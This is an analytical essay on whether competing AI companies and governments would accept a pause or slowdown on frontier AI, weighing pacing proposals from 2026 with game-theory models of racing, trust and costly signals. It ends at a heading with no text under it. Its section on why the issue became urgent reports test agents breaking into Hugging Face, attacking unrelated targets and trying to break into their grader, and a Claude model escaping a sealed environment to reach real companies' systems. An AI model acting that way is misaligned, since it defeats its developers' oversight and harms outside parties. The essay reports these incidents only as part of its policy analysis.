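# Would rival AI developers accept an agreement to pause or slow down?

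## What is being offered, and to whom

A frontier developer is a company or state programme that trains AI systems among the most capable in existence. Proposals that these developers should stop, slow or limit their work go back at least to 2023, when an open letter asked for a six-month pause. In the autumn of 2026, several of the companies' chief executives took up the idea. The companies compete for customers, staff and investors, while the United States and China compete for the lead in a technology that both governments treat as a source of national power. A company or government that accepts a limit therefore has to consider what its rivals will do in the meantime. The details of the offer also matter, because people use "pause" for proposals that would stop very different things.

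### The parties

On 12 September 2026, the four biggest American AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). The occasion was *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly agreed with him. Even so, Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

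The same article reports Amodei's estimate that only a few months usually separate the leading US companies from each other, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. He has an interest in the matter and the figures are rough, but they give a sense of scale. If a company with a three-month lead over a domestic rival pauses for six weeks while the rival keeps going, it loses nearly half its lead. The same pause would reduce a lead of six to twelve months over a Chinese developer by between 12 and 23 per cent.

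A company can halt its own work but cannot bind a competitor, and competitors who agree among themselves to hold back a product may breach competition law. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Altman was less worried, saying in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that OpenAI needed neither legislation nor an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Shareholders are another constraint. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that the company had warned investors in its filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

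Governments have powers that no company has. Washington can bind every developer in the United States by law, decide which chips leave the country, and negotiate with Beijing. But different people hold those powers. Amodei addresses his proposals for a law to Congress, while President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November that the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

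Beijing can regulate Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, in the same way. American executives cite these companies' progress as a reason for caution about slowing down, but the international part of Amodei's plan consists of talks between governments. Under that plan, a Chinese company would receive its offer from Beijing, on terms Beijing had negotiated.

### How developers make a frontier model

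A developer first needs compute, meaning specialised chips and the calculations done on them. In pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, the model learns its basic abilities from a very large amount of data. Later training turns it into a system that follows instructions, uses tools and carries out long tasks. The developer's own staff then use the model, partly to build the next one, and the developer eventually releases it to customers.

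An agreement can apply at any of these stages, and the choice affects both how much developers give up and who would notice a breach. Outsiders can track chip shipments and product releases, but the stages between them happen inside the company. Anthropic decided to move the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or will see when the work begins.

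Developers can also shift work from a restricted stage to an unrestricted one. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has continued smaller-scale research during that same delay, which Amodei says will recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it. Pausing pretraining for six weeks therefore delays progress by somewhat less than six weeks, and a rival assessing such an offer has to estimate the difference.

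### Forms of restraint

A pause stops a defined activity, either for a fixed time or until the developer meets some condition. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security. The definition affects how much a pause restricts and how long it lasts. A ban on training runs above a set amount of compute still allows smaller runs, and if a pause lasts "until the safeguards are ready", whoever judges the safeguards decides when it ends.

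A slowdown, which the industry now calls pacing, limits how fast capabilities advance and lets development continue. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) describes an early version, in which the leading projects would agree to cap the yearly growth of capability at the frontier. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as a jurisdiction moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability come into existence. Under a yearly cap, a developer that started close enough to a dangerous level could still reach it before anyone was ready. The second definition would let a developer move as fast as it liked below the specified level.

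A capability ceiling bars developers from going above a certain level until someone raises the limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes such limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, to be relaxed as safety techniques improve. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains that models make by reasoning step by step, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. If perplexity were the only test, a developer could make its systems a good deal more capable without exceeding the measured limit.

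A waiting period is a set time after training during which a developer may not use a new model for a given purpose. In 2026, the purpose under discussion is building the model's successor. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, but its CEO, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

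Suppose that a developer takes 120 days to get from one model to the next. If no useful work happens during a 60-day wait, the cycle grows to 180 days and progress slows by a third. Now suppose that AI assistance has cut the work to 30 days. The same wait stretches the cycle to 90 days, and progress slows by two-thirds. So the more AI contributes to the research, the more the rule slows progress, and the cycle never falls below 60 days however fast the research becomes. A 14-day wait has a weaker effect of the same kind, slowing the 120-day cycle by about a tenth and the 30-day cycle by about a third.

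The calculations overstate the rule's effect, because researchers would keep working with the older model during the wait. Anthropic also exempts safety work, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which research counts as safety and which as capabilities.

The last form is a delayed release. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost a large part of a several-month lead as a result. Delaying release protects the public from misuse of the model, but the developer loses sales. On its own, a delay does not stop the developer from using the model internally, so it offers little to anyone mainly worried about AI that speeds up AI research.

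### Four routes to restraint

Any of these forms can come about in several ways. Anthropic's 14-day wait is unilateral, meaning the company adopted it regardless of what its rivals might do. A company can adopt unilateral restraint quickly because it needs nobody else's consent, but it can drop it just as quickly. It also doesn't learn what its rivals are doing. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies work to comparable standards.

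A developer can instead promise to restrain itself if named rivals do the same. Anthropic made a conditional pledge of this kind in June 2026. Tech Trenches dismissed it, arguing that the company would never have to keep it because at least one rival would always decline. That objection is fair when a pledge requires every competitor to join, but weaker when it names only two or three. Rivals can judge whether the offer is serious partly by which companies it names.

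Rivals can also negotiate a joint agreement, in which each has a say over the terms. In November 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, added that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries. Their governments have also set up a dialogue in which they expect to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes. None of these arrangements requires either country to slow its AI development.

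Finally, someone with power over a developer can impose restraint, by law or by force. On 16 November, days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department gave China no say when it tightened the country's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. A domestic law is also an imposition, but a company may have reasons to ask for one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei sets out principles for a federal law that would bind Anthropic and its American competitors. For a company that would gladly slow down if the others did, such a law serves the same purpose as a conditional pledge, with the state ensuring that the others slow down too.

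That solution works only within a country, because no legislature has authority over both the United States and China. A restraint that covers both has to rest on an agreement, on parallel decisions that each government can reverse, or on pressure from one side against the other.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

Amodei gave two reasons for his September essay. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building more capable AI systems, speeding up each further step. In its full form, an AI system would design and develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that this has not happened and is not inevitable. The partial form is already under way. Freedom Bunker reports that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems. But a company could automate most of its programming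 without progressing much faster if its researchers were mainly short of chips or good ideas.

According to The Straits Times, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. If that is right, a six-week delay now gives up what would once have been almost twelve weeks of progress. As development speeds up, the danger grows, and developers give up more progress by holding back.

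Sceptics doubt that any of this is a turning point. In Scientific American, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa saw no real cause for concern and expected AI simply to keep progressing. The magazine also quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who accuses the big companies of jumping on a "hype train". A rival who shares these doubts has less reason to accept a slowdown and some reason to suspect the motives of whoever proposes one.

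Amodei's other reason was an incident in July 2026, when a large group of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time. Amodei says they attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to break into the program that graded them.

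Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei fears that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm, equally badly aligned with its makers' intentions, could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's extrapolation, and the incident cannot confirm it. The incident did show that agents could escape the control of a leading developer during a test. Anthropic could not dismiss this as a competitor's problem, because in one of its own tests Claude had left a supposedly sealed environment and reached the systems of three real companies, as Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* recounts.

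So two competitors had reason to worry about their own systems, whatever they thought of each other. A worried developer may still turn down an offer because the terms are poor, it does not believe the other side, or it expects to win. Google can keep releasing models, Trump can refuse international limits, and Beijing can decline a freeze while it is behind. Why would a party that is free to refuse an agreement accept one?

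## When restraint is worth more than racing

A developer will accept an agreement if it expects to do better under it than by refusing. If it refuses, the race continues, one side wins, and there is some chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. The value it places on that prospect is its no-deal payoff. A developer that considers the race safe and expects to win has a high no-deal payoff, so it will want a lot in return for slowing down. One that expects to lose, or fears what the winner might release, has a lower no-deal payoff and may accept modest terms. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, can show at what point a developer would switch from refusing to accepting.

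### Two equal rivals

Suppose two developers are equally strong. Winning is worth 100 points to each, losing is worth 0, and a disaster means a loss of 100 points for both. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers only illustrate how they interact.

If both race, each wins with probability p, provided that no disaster happens. Writing r_R for the risk of disaster in a race, each developer expects

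(1 − r_R) × p × 100 − 100 × r_R

The first part is the prize, reduced by the chance of a disaster and the chance of losing. The second is the expected damage. If both hold back, the disaster risk is r_P, each wins with probability s, and each pays a cost c for the delay, such as lost revenue and idle chips. Each then expects

(1 − r_P) × s × 100 − 100 × r_P − c

Equal rivals each win half the time, so p and s are both 0.5. Suppose the risk of disaster is 10 per cent in a race and 4 per cent under restraint. Racing is then worth 45 − 10 = 35 points, and restraint is worth 48 − 4 − c, or 44 − c. Both developers therefore prefer the agreement if c, the loss from delay, is less than 9 points for each of them.

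Those 9 points come entirely from the fall in risk. When the chances of winning stay equal, each percentage point of risk that an agreement removes is worth 1.5 points to each side, one point for the damage avoided and half a point for the expected prize that the disaster would have destroyed. Only the size of the reduction matters here, not the initial level of risk. A developer that expects a pause to cut the danger from 5 per cent to 2 per cent would give up as much as 4.5 points for one, while a developer that puts the danger at 30 per cent with or without a pause has no reason to give up anything. The value of a pause therefore depends heavily on what safety researchers could achieve in the extra time.

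The agreement must also leave each side's chance of winning roughly unchanged. If one developer expects the terms to reduce its chance from 50 to 40 per cent, restraint is worth only 34.4 to it, even if the delay itself has no downside, and it refuses. Rivals who start from unequal positions face this problem from the start, which is why they bargain over terms.

### The temptation to race alone

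Each developer also has to consider what happens if only one of them holds back. This example leaves out any loss from delay and assumes that a developer racing alone wins 90 per cent of the time. The risk of disaster is 7 per cent, between the figures for the other two cases, because only one side is cutting corners. The lone racer expects 0.93 × 90 − 7 = 76.7, while the developer that held back expects 0.93 × 10 − 7 = 2.3.

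If the rival holds back, a developer scores 76.7 by racing and 44 by holding back. If the rival races, the developer scores 35 by racing and 2.3 by holding back. Racing is 32.7 points better either way, so both race and get 35, although both would prefer the 44 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) finds the same structure in the usual case for racing, which the paper goes on to dispute.

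Trust cannot solve a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by racing. The two could reach the better outcome, mutual restraint, only if something such as inspections backed by penalties removed the advantage of cheating.

### When trust is enough

The dilemma depends on how dangerous it is to race alone. If a developer that races alone has a risk r of disaster, its expected payoff is 90 − 190 × r. Once r passes about 24 per cent, that falls below 44, the payoff from mutual restraint, and a developer that is sure its rival will hold back would rather hold back too.

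The situation is now an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it is confident enough that the other will also hold back. Game theorists also call it a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other's help. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable in such a game, because each developer does best by doing what it expects its rival to do.

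How confident a developer must be that its rival will hold back depends on how risky racing is. Suppose the risk is 25 per cent when one side races and 30 per cent when both do. Restraint then beats racing by only 1.5 points if the rival holds back, but does worse by 22.5 points if the rival races. A developer should therefore hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 22.5 ÷ (22.5 + 1.5), or about 94 per cent, likely to do the same. At risks of 35 and 40 per cent, the gain rises to 20.5 points and the loss falls to 18.5, so about 47 per cent is enough.

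| Risk if one races / both race | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% / 10% | 76.7 | 44 | 35 | 2.3 | No level is enough |
| 25% / 30% | 42.5 | 44 | 5 | −17.5 | 94% |
| 35% / 40% | 23.5 | 44 | −10 | −28.5 | 47% |

The change from a dilemma to an assurance game therefore makes little difference at first. When the risk is just above 24 per cent, a developer needs to be nearly certain that its rival will hold back, and competitors rarely are. As the risk grows, ordinary confidence is enough, and anything that makes a rival's promise more believable can change the decision. If the rival is certain to race, holding back is the better choice only when the risk from one developer racing alone is above about 81 per cent, assuming the risk stays five percentage points higher when both race.

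People who argue publicly about an AI treaty often disagree about which of these games applies. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that being months behind could mean being left behind for good, so any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable. Hunter Ash, another opponent of a treaty, has written that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 per cent, because a side wins if it secretly builds an obedient superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post that quotes both men, presents a small model in response.

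In that model, nothing happens if neither side builds. A side that builds alone is certain to create a superintelligence but may lose control of it. The race turns from a dilemma into a stag hunt once the chance of losing control exceeds W ÷ (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss in a disaster. If the loss equals the value of winning, this threshold is 50 per cent, close to Ash's figure. It falls to 10 per cent if the loss is nine times the value of winning, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times.

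The 24 per cent in the example above is lower than the post's 50 per cent, although in both a disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good. The main reason is that the two rivals in the example keep developing under restraint and each still has an even chance of the prize, while in the post a pause means that nobody gets it. A slowdown should therefore be easier to accept than a ban.

The post's crossover doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, which seems to answer Aschenbrenner's worry, but the confidence each side needs that its rival will hold back does. Suppose a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and the chance of losing control is 20 per cent. By the post's payoffs, each side then needs to be 44 per cent confident if losing the race is as bad as winning is good, and 62 per cent confident if losing is three times as bad. A government that greatly fears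 losing can still prefer mutual restraint, but it will want better proof that its rival is complying.

The ratio of D to W is also debatable. One commenter on the post pointed out that a leader who expects advanced AI to defeat ageing has a personal reason to hurry, since they might die during a delay. For such a leader, the benefit of winning might be nearly as large as the harm from a disaster, which would move the crossover back towards 50 per cent.

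### Enmity, numbers and information

The danger of a race is fixed in these examples, but in reality it depends on how the competitors behave. Two of the published models show how competition itself increases the danger.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

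A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 minus its "enmity" towards a rival if that rival succeeds. Everybody gets 0 in a disaster. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it minds a rival's victory as much as a disaster.

If the maximum capability is 1, a team can make up for the largest possible gap in ability by dropping every precaution. The paper's formulas then give these probabilities of disaster:

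| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Adding teams raises the danger in most cases, and so does enmity between them. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own. They then have no particular reason to think that a little less safety would decide the race, whereas a team that knows a rival is right behind it has a strong reason to think so.

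The teams in this model cannot agree to pause. They only choose how careful to be, so the result measures how bad the outcome might get without a deal. For a company considering an offer, the result suggests that refusing becomes riskier as the number of hostile competitors grows. But having more of these competitors also makes an agreement harder to complete, because more of them have to join.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax the assumption that the best performer always wins. They add a measure of decisiveness, which is how strongly a lead in performance affects the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.5 on their scale, the leader has a 62 per cent chance of winning if decisiveness is 1 and a more than 99 per cent chance if it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because sacrificing a little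 safety greatly improves a developer's odds of winning.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors find that openness about capabilities reduces the overall danger unless the race is highly decisive. When states learn each other's capabilities, some discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are close and cut safety drastically. The paper notes that fear of a German atomic bomb drove the American project in the Second World War, and that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail.

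Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Publishing capabilities could make such a race worse if a few months' lead decides who wins, but should calm it if rivals can still catch up. Whether a lead in AI is decisive is therefore one of the main questions in judging the value of an agreement, and nobody has settled it.

### How much worse than losing a disaster has to be

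In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse than a rival's victory at full enmity. This excludes the fear behind most proposals for a pause, that everybody might permanently lose control of AI. Later authors allow a disaster to be worse than defeat, and many of them find that an agreement is possible.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions often used to justify an American race to superintelligence: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that the same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous, because a rival facing permanent military inferiority has reason to go to war before it is too late. They add that the race raises the risk of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name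 for the assurance game. Their argument is for people who accept both assumptions. A government that expects AI to bring only a modest military advantage has less reason to race, but also less reason to fear that its rival's success will provoke a war.

RAND, an American research organisation, has put the trade-off into one inequality. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, consider two equal countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated programme. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic and military relevance. The first country to develop it gets A, the other gets B, and if either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that keeps to its normal programme while its rival accelerates gets there first with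 a probability x, which is less than one half. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and a coordination game, in which mutual restraint is also stable, if c is larger. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. Suppose, for illustration, that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.1. Accelerating alone then gains 0.4 × 80 = 32, so restraint can hold only if the danger costs each country more than 32. If the loser shared more of the benefits and got 60, the figure would drop to 16. Making defeat less painful can therefore do as much for an agreement as making people more afraid of a disaster.

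Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad states must think a disaster would be before they choose restraint. Two states choose between racing towards superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk that the winner loses control, and a moratorium that removes the risk. If the states are equal, the winner takes everything, and both know fairly well what it takes to win, the preprint's formulas imply that both race when the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each stops if it expects the other to, a situation the paper calls Trust. Above 8.9 times, each stops whatever the other does.

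Greater uncertainty about what it takes to build a superintelligence lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners gives a less reliable advantage. If that uncertainty stays low but the winner gains only 70 per cent of everything, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 5.9. In both cases, trust decides the outcome across the wide range between the thresholds. The thresholds also depend on the assumed 15 per cent risk. With a 5 per cent risk, the lower threshold rises from 1.6 to 2.9.

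Roussel and his co-authors argue that governments increasingly see the harm from losing control of AI as high. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. They cite expert statements, opinion polls and new safety institutes, which do suggest growing concern. But the model depends on how large the harm is relative to the value of winning, and people who see AI as more dangerous may also see winning as more valuable.

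*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much gloomier conclusion. In its model, the size of the catastrophe does not affect a competitor's decision to deploy. There is a "suicide region" in which rivals race ahead even though they expect to end up worse off than if they had nothing, and a greater catastrophe makes that region larger. The result applies to races where the winner takes nearly everything and followers get little.

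The last row of the payoff table above shows how rational competitors could end up there. When both race at a 40 per cent risk, each expects −10. A developer that stops alone expects −28.5, because its rival may still cause the disaster and, if it doesn't, will almost certainly win. Fear of disaster is therefore not enough reason for either to stop first. An agreement could help because it changes what both do at once, but only if each believes the other will keep it. The paper suggests that private liability could also help, by making a developer answerable for the danger it creates.

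### Races that unfold over time

A single choice between racing and stopping ignores developers' ability to watch each other and change course. Abraham and her co-authors extend their model to a series of rounds, and AGI could arrive in any of them. Each country holds back until the other cheats, then accelerates permanently. A country that cheats therefore has only one round to exploit its advantage.

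In the earlier illustrative figures, accelerating alone gained 32. Here we also assume that the countries' returns before AGI arrives are the same at either speed. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any round, cheating gains only a tenth of 32, so restraint holds if the danger lowers each country's payoff by more than 3.2. If the chance is 50 per cent, the danger has to lower it by more than 16.

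An agreement should therefore be easier to reach while AGI still looks distant. Recursive self-improvement makes agreement harder, since it could raise the chance that someone takes the decisive step before others have time to respond. A company that slows down also loses customers to rivals well before AGI arrives, and if those losses are large, the danger must be larger too for restraint to be worth more than racing.

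Fudenberg and Koh published a model of this kind in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), twelve days after Amodei's September essay. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a standstill to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. As long as the more capable firm stays at or below the level safety research has reached, there is no risk of disaster. Above that level, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible, and the risk does not fall as the gap widens. "Pacing" means that the firms advance together exactly as fast as safety research does.

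The outcome depends on how high the rate of disaster in a race is, compared with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g) × (α − β), the firms cannot keep up joint pacing.
- Between that and (1 − g) × α, either pacing or racing can persist.
- Above (1 − g) × α, permanent racing is no longer stable, while pacing is.

Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed, α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If g rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research lowers the cutoffs because the firms give up less growth by keeping to the safe speed.

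In the middle range, firms can get stuck racing. In one of the paper's examples, the disaster rate is 0.9, just below the upper cutoff. A firm with a small lead slows down and lets its rival catch up, hoping that both will then pace. If the rival does pace, the leader earns more than it would have by racing. If the rival keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, against 0.3448 for racing from the start. That loss is only about 1.5 per cent, but it is enough to make a profit-maximising firm refuse to slow down.

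Fudenberg and Koh also show that, as long as the risk is not so high that racing is self-defeating, permanent pacing is possible if and only if each firm prefers it to permanent racing at every point. The threat of a renewed race deters both firms from defecting. This is close to the simple comparison between 44 and 35, except that firms can punish defection, which they can't do in the prisoner's dilemma. Patient firms find it easier to cooperate, since most of the danger comes later in the race. Hidden progress makes cooperation harder, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds.

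The firms in the model care only about profits, so a disaster costs them only their future income. Firms that also cared about the public would slow down under a wider range of conditions. On the other hand, both firms in the model know the rate of disaster and the speed of safety research, while real developers have to guess.

### When the parties disagree about the risk

The most obvious objection to all these calculations is that the parties would put different numbers into them. Abraham and her co-authors assume that both countries assess the benefits and dangers in the same way, and list differing perceptions as a limitation. Roussel and his co-authors leave unequal beliefs about the cost of a disaster to future work. Emery-Xu and his co-authors study uncertainty about how capable each side is, but not about how dangerous the technology is, which is what people in AI disagree about most.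 A party that sees little risk in racing will refuse an agreement that its rival thinks essential, however it is worded.

However, the two sides can disagree about the risk and still both accept an agreement, as long as each finds that its own condition holds. For example, one of the two equal rivals might think an agreement would cut the risk of disaster from 10 per cent to 4, while the other thinks it would cut it from 3 per cent to 1. The agreement is then worth 9 points to the first and 3 to the second. If each loses 2 points from the delay, both accept, even though the first thinks the race is more than three times as dangerous as the second does. They can also fear different disasters, such as losing control of an AI and terrorists misusing one, provided the same restraint reduces both dangers.

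The agreement is harder to keep than to accept. Suppose the worried side puts the risk at 35 per cent if one side races and 40 per cent if both do, while the sceptic puts it at 7 and 10 per cent. Both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but the sceptic still faces a prisoner's dilemma, because by its own figures it would gain by cheating. The worried side needs only 47 per cent confidence that the sceptic will show restraint, but it can see this incentive to cheat and has no reason for any confidence. It therefore races too, with an expected payoff of −10. One sceptic is enough to cause a race that neither side wants, unless the agreement makes cheating unprofitable.

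Smaller disagreements need not have this effect. If the sceptic puts the risks at 30 and 35 per cent, it needs about 65 per cent confidence in its rival, while the worried side still needs 47 per cent. Both conditions can be met at once. Each side must also believe that the other's condition is met, because a developer that privately wants restraint will still race if it thinks its rival sees no danger. Abraham and her co-authors therefore want governments to build cooperation on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows about them and knows that the other does too.

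Public statements give a rough idea of how likely some leaders think an AI catastrophe is. According to the forum post, Amodei and Musk have each put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Altman has said only that it is not zero, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, that it is probably not negligible. In the post's model, a leader who puts the chance at 10 per cent prefers mutual restraint if a disaster would be more than nine times as bad as winning would be good.

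These figures are weaker evidence than they seem of whether the same people would accept a particular agreement. They estimate the overall chance of a catastrophe, but a party deciding on an offer needs to know how much the offer would reduce that chance. In the post, stopping removes all of it. A 14-day wait before using a new model would remove much less, and even a leader who is very worried about AI could reasonably think it not worth the trouble.

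A leader's estimate of the risk is also private. A company that is behind can gain by exaggerating the danger, since a pause would give it time to catch up, and one that is ahead can gain by playing it down. Rivals know this, so they will look at what a developer gives up as well as what it says.

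## How a rival's offer becomes believable

A developer that fears an accident and one that wants time to catch up can propose a pause in the same words. A rival that cannot tell which kind it is dealing with may end up being the only one to hold back.

### Costly signals

The political scientist Andrew Kydd analyses this problem in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), mainly with the Cold War in mind. Kydd calls a party trustworthy if it would rather cooperate with a cooperative rival than take advantage of it, and untrustworthy if it would rather take advantage. Each side knows whether it is trustworthy but has to guess whether the other is.

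Kydd uses the term "reassurance" for trying to convince the other side of one's good intentions. He argues that it works through costly signals, which are acts that a sincere party would take but an insincere one would not, because it would lose too much.

The payoffs from the previous section show how much a developer might have to give up in such an act. Suppose a sincere developer puts the risk of disaster at 35 per cent if one side races and 40 per cent if both do. If its rival believes it, both hold back and it gets 44 points instead of the −10 it would get if both raced, so being believed is worth 54 points. Suppose an insincere developer puts those risks at 7 and 10 per cent. If its rival believes it and holds back, it races alone and gets 76.7 points instead of the 35 it would get if both raced, so being believed is worth 41.7 points.

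A sincere developer and an insincere one both gain from making a promise that requires no sacrifice, so both make it. But if the gesture means giving up 48 points, only the sincere developer still gains. Any sacrifice between 41.7 and 54 points would distinguish the two.

A sacrifice that is equally hard on sincere and insincere developers can't always make an offer believable. If the sincere developer is less worried and puts the risks at 25 and 30 per cent, being believed is worth only 39 points to it, and an insincere rival would give up more to be trusted than the sincere one would. The sincere developer then needs a gesture that would be harder on an insincere one. Giving up part of a lead may work, because a developer that secretly plans to race needs its lead more than one that expects both sides to slow down.

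### How much a move should change a rival's mind

A signal rarely proves whether a developer is sincere, so a rival has to work with probabilities. Suppose the rival is 50 per cent confident that a developer is sincere, and that a sincere developer would be 80 per cent likely to delay a training run and an insincere one 40 per cent likely. Among 100 such developers, 40 of the 50 sincere ones would delay, and so would 20 of the 50 insincere ones. A rival that sees a delay should now be 67 per cent confident (40 ÷ 60) that the developer is sincere.

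If each of the 50 insincere developers has only a 5 per cent chance of making the move, 2.5 of them would make it on average. Confidence then rises to 40 ÷ 42.5, or 94 per cent.

| Chance that an insincere developer makes the move | Confidence after the move, starting from 50% | Confidence if the move never comes, starting from 50% | Confidence after the move, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
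| 80% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 40% | 67% | 25% | 18% |
| 5% | 94% | 17% | 64% |

A bare promise belongs in the top row because sincere and insincere developers are equally likely to make one. The last column shows that a rival that starts out very suspicious remains doubtful even after a move that few insincere developers would make.

Even 94 per cent confidence that a rival is sincere only just meets the level that a developer needed in the previous section when it put the risks at 25 and 30 per cent. The developer also needs to know that its rival will hold back, which is less likely, because a sincere rival will still race if it distrusts the developer. Both sides therefore have to send signals, and one of them has to go first.

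### Small steps, announced in advance

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for one side to make the first concession, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. That side announces a small concession in advance and explains that it is part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension. It makes the concession on schedule, in a form the other side can check, and invites a response without demanding one. If the other side responds, the next concession is larger. If it doesn't, the first side continues with small concessions for a while. Throughout, it keeps enough strength to defend itself.

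In June 1963, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states also refrained. Eight weeks later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground. The speech did not achieve this by itself. The governments had been negotiating for years, and both superpowers had finished large series of atmospheric tests in 1962, so neither gave up much by stopping.

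Small steps limit what the first side can lose, but an insincere rival also gives up little by taking them. In one of Kydd's models, the two sides interact twice, first over a minor issue and then over a major one. If the first issue is too minor, an untrustworthy side cooperates on it to win trust, then exploits that trust on the second.

Osgood's answer would be to keep making moves. A move that a sincere developer is twice as likely to make as an insincere one raises confidence from 50 to 67 per cent, and three more of the same strength raise it to 80, 89 and 94 per cent. Four small moves can therefore be as convincing as one large one, if each is a separate test. Often they are not, because a developer that faked the first move to win trust will probably fake the second. The moves therefore have to grow until a developer would lose more by faking them than it would gain.

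### The 2023 letter

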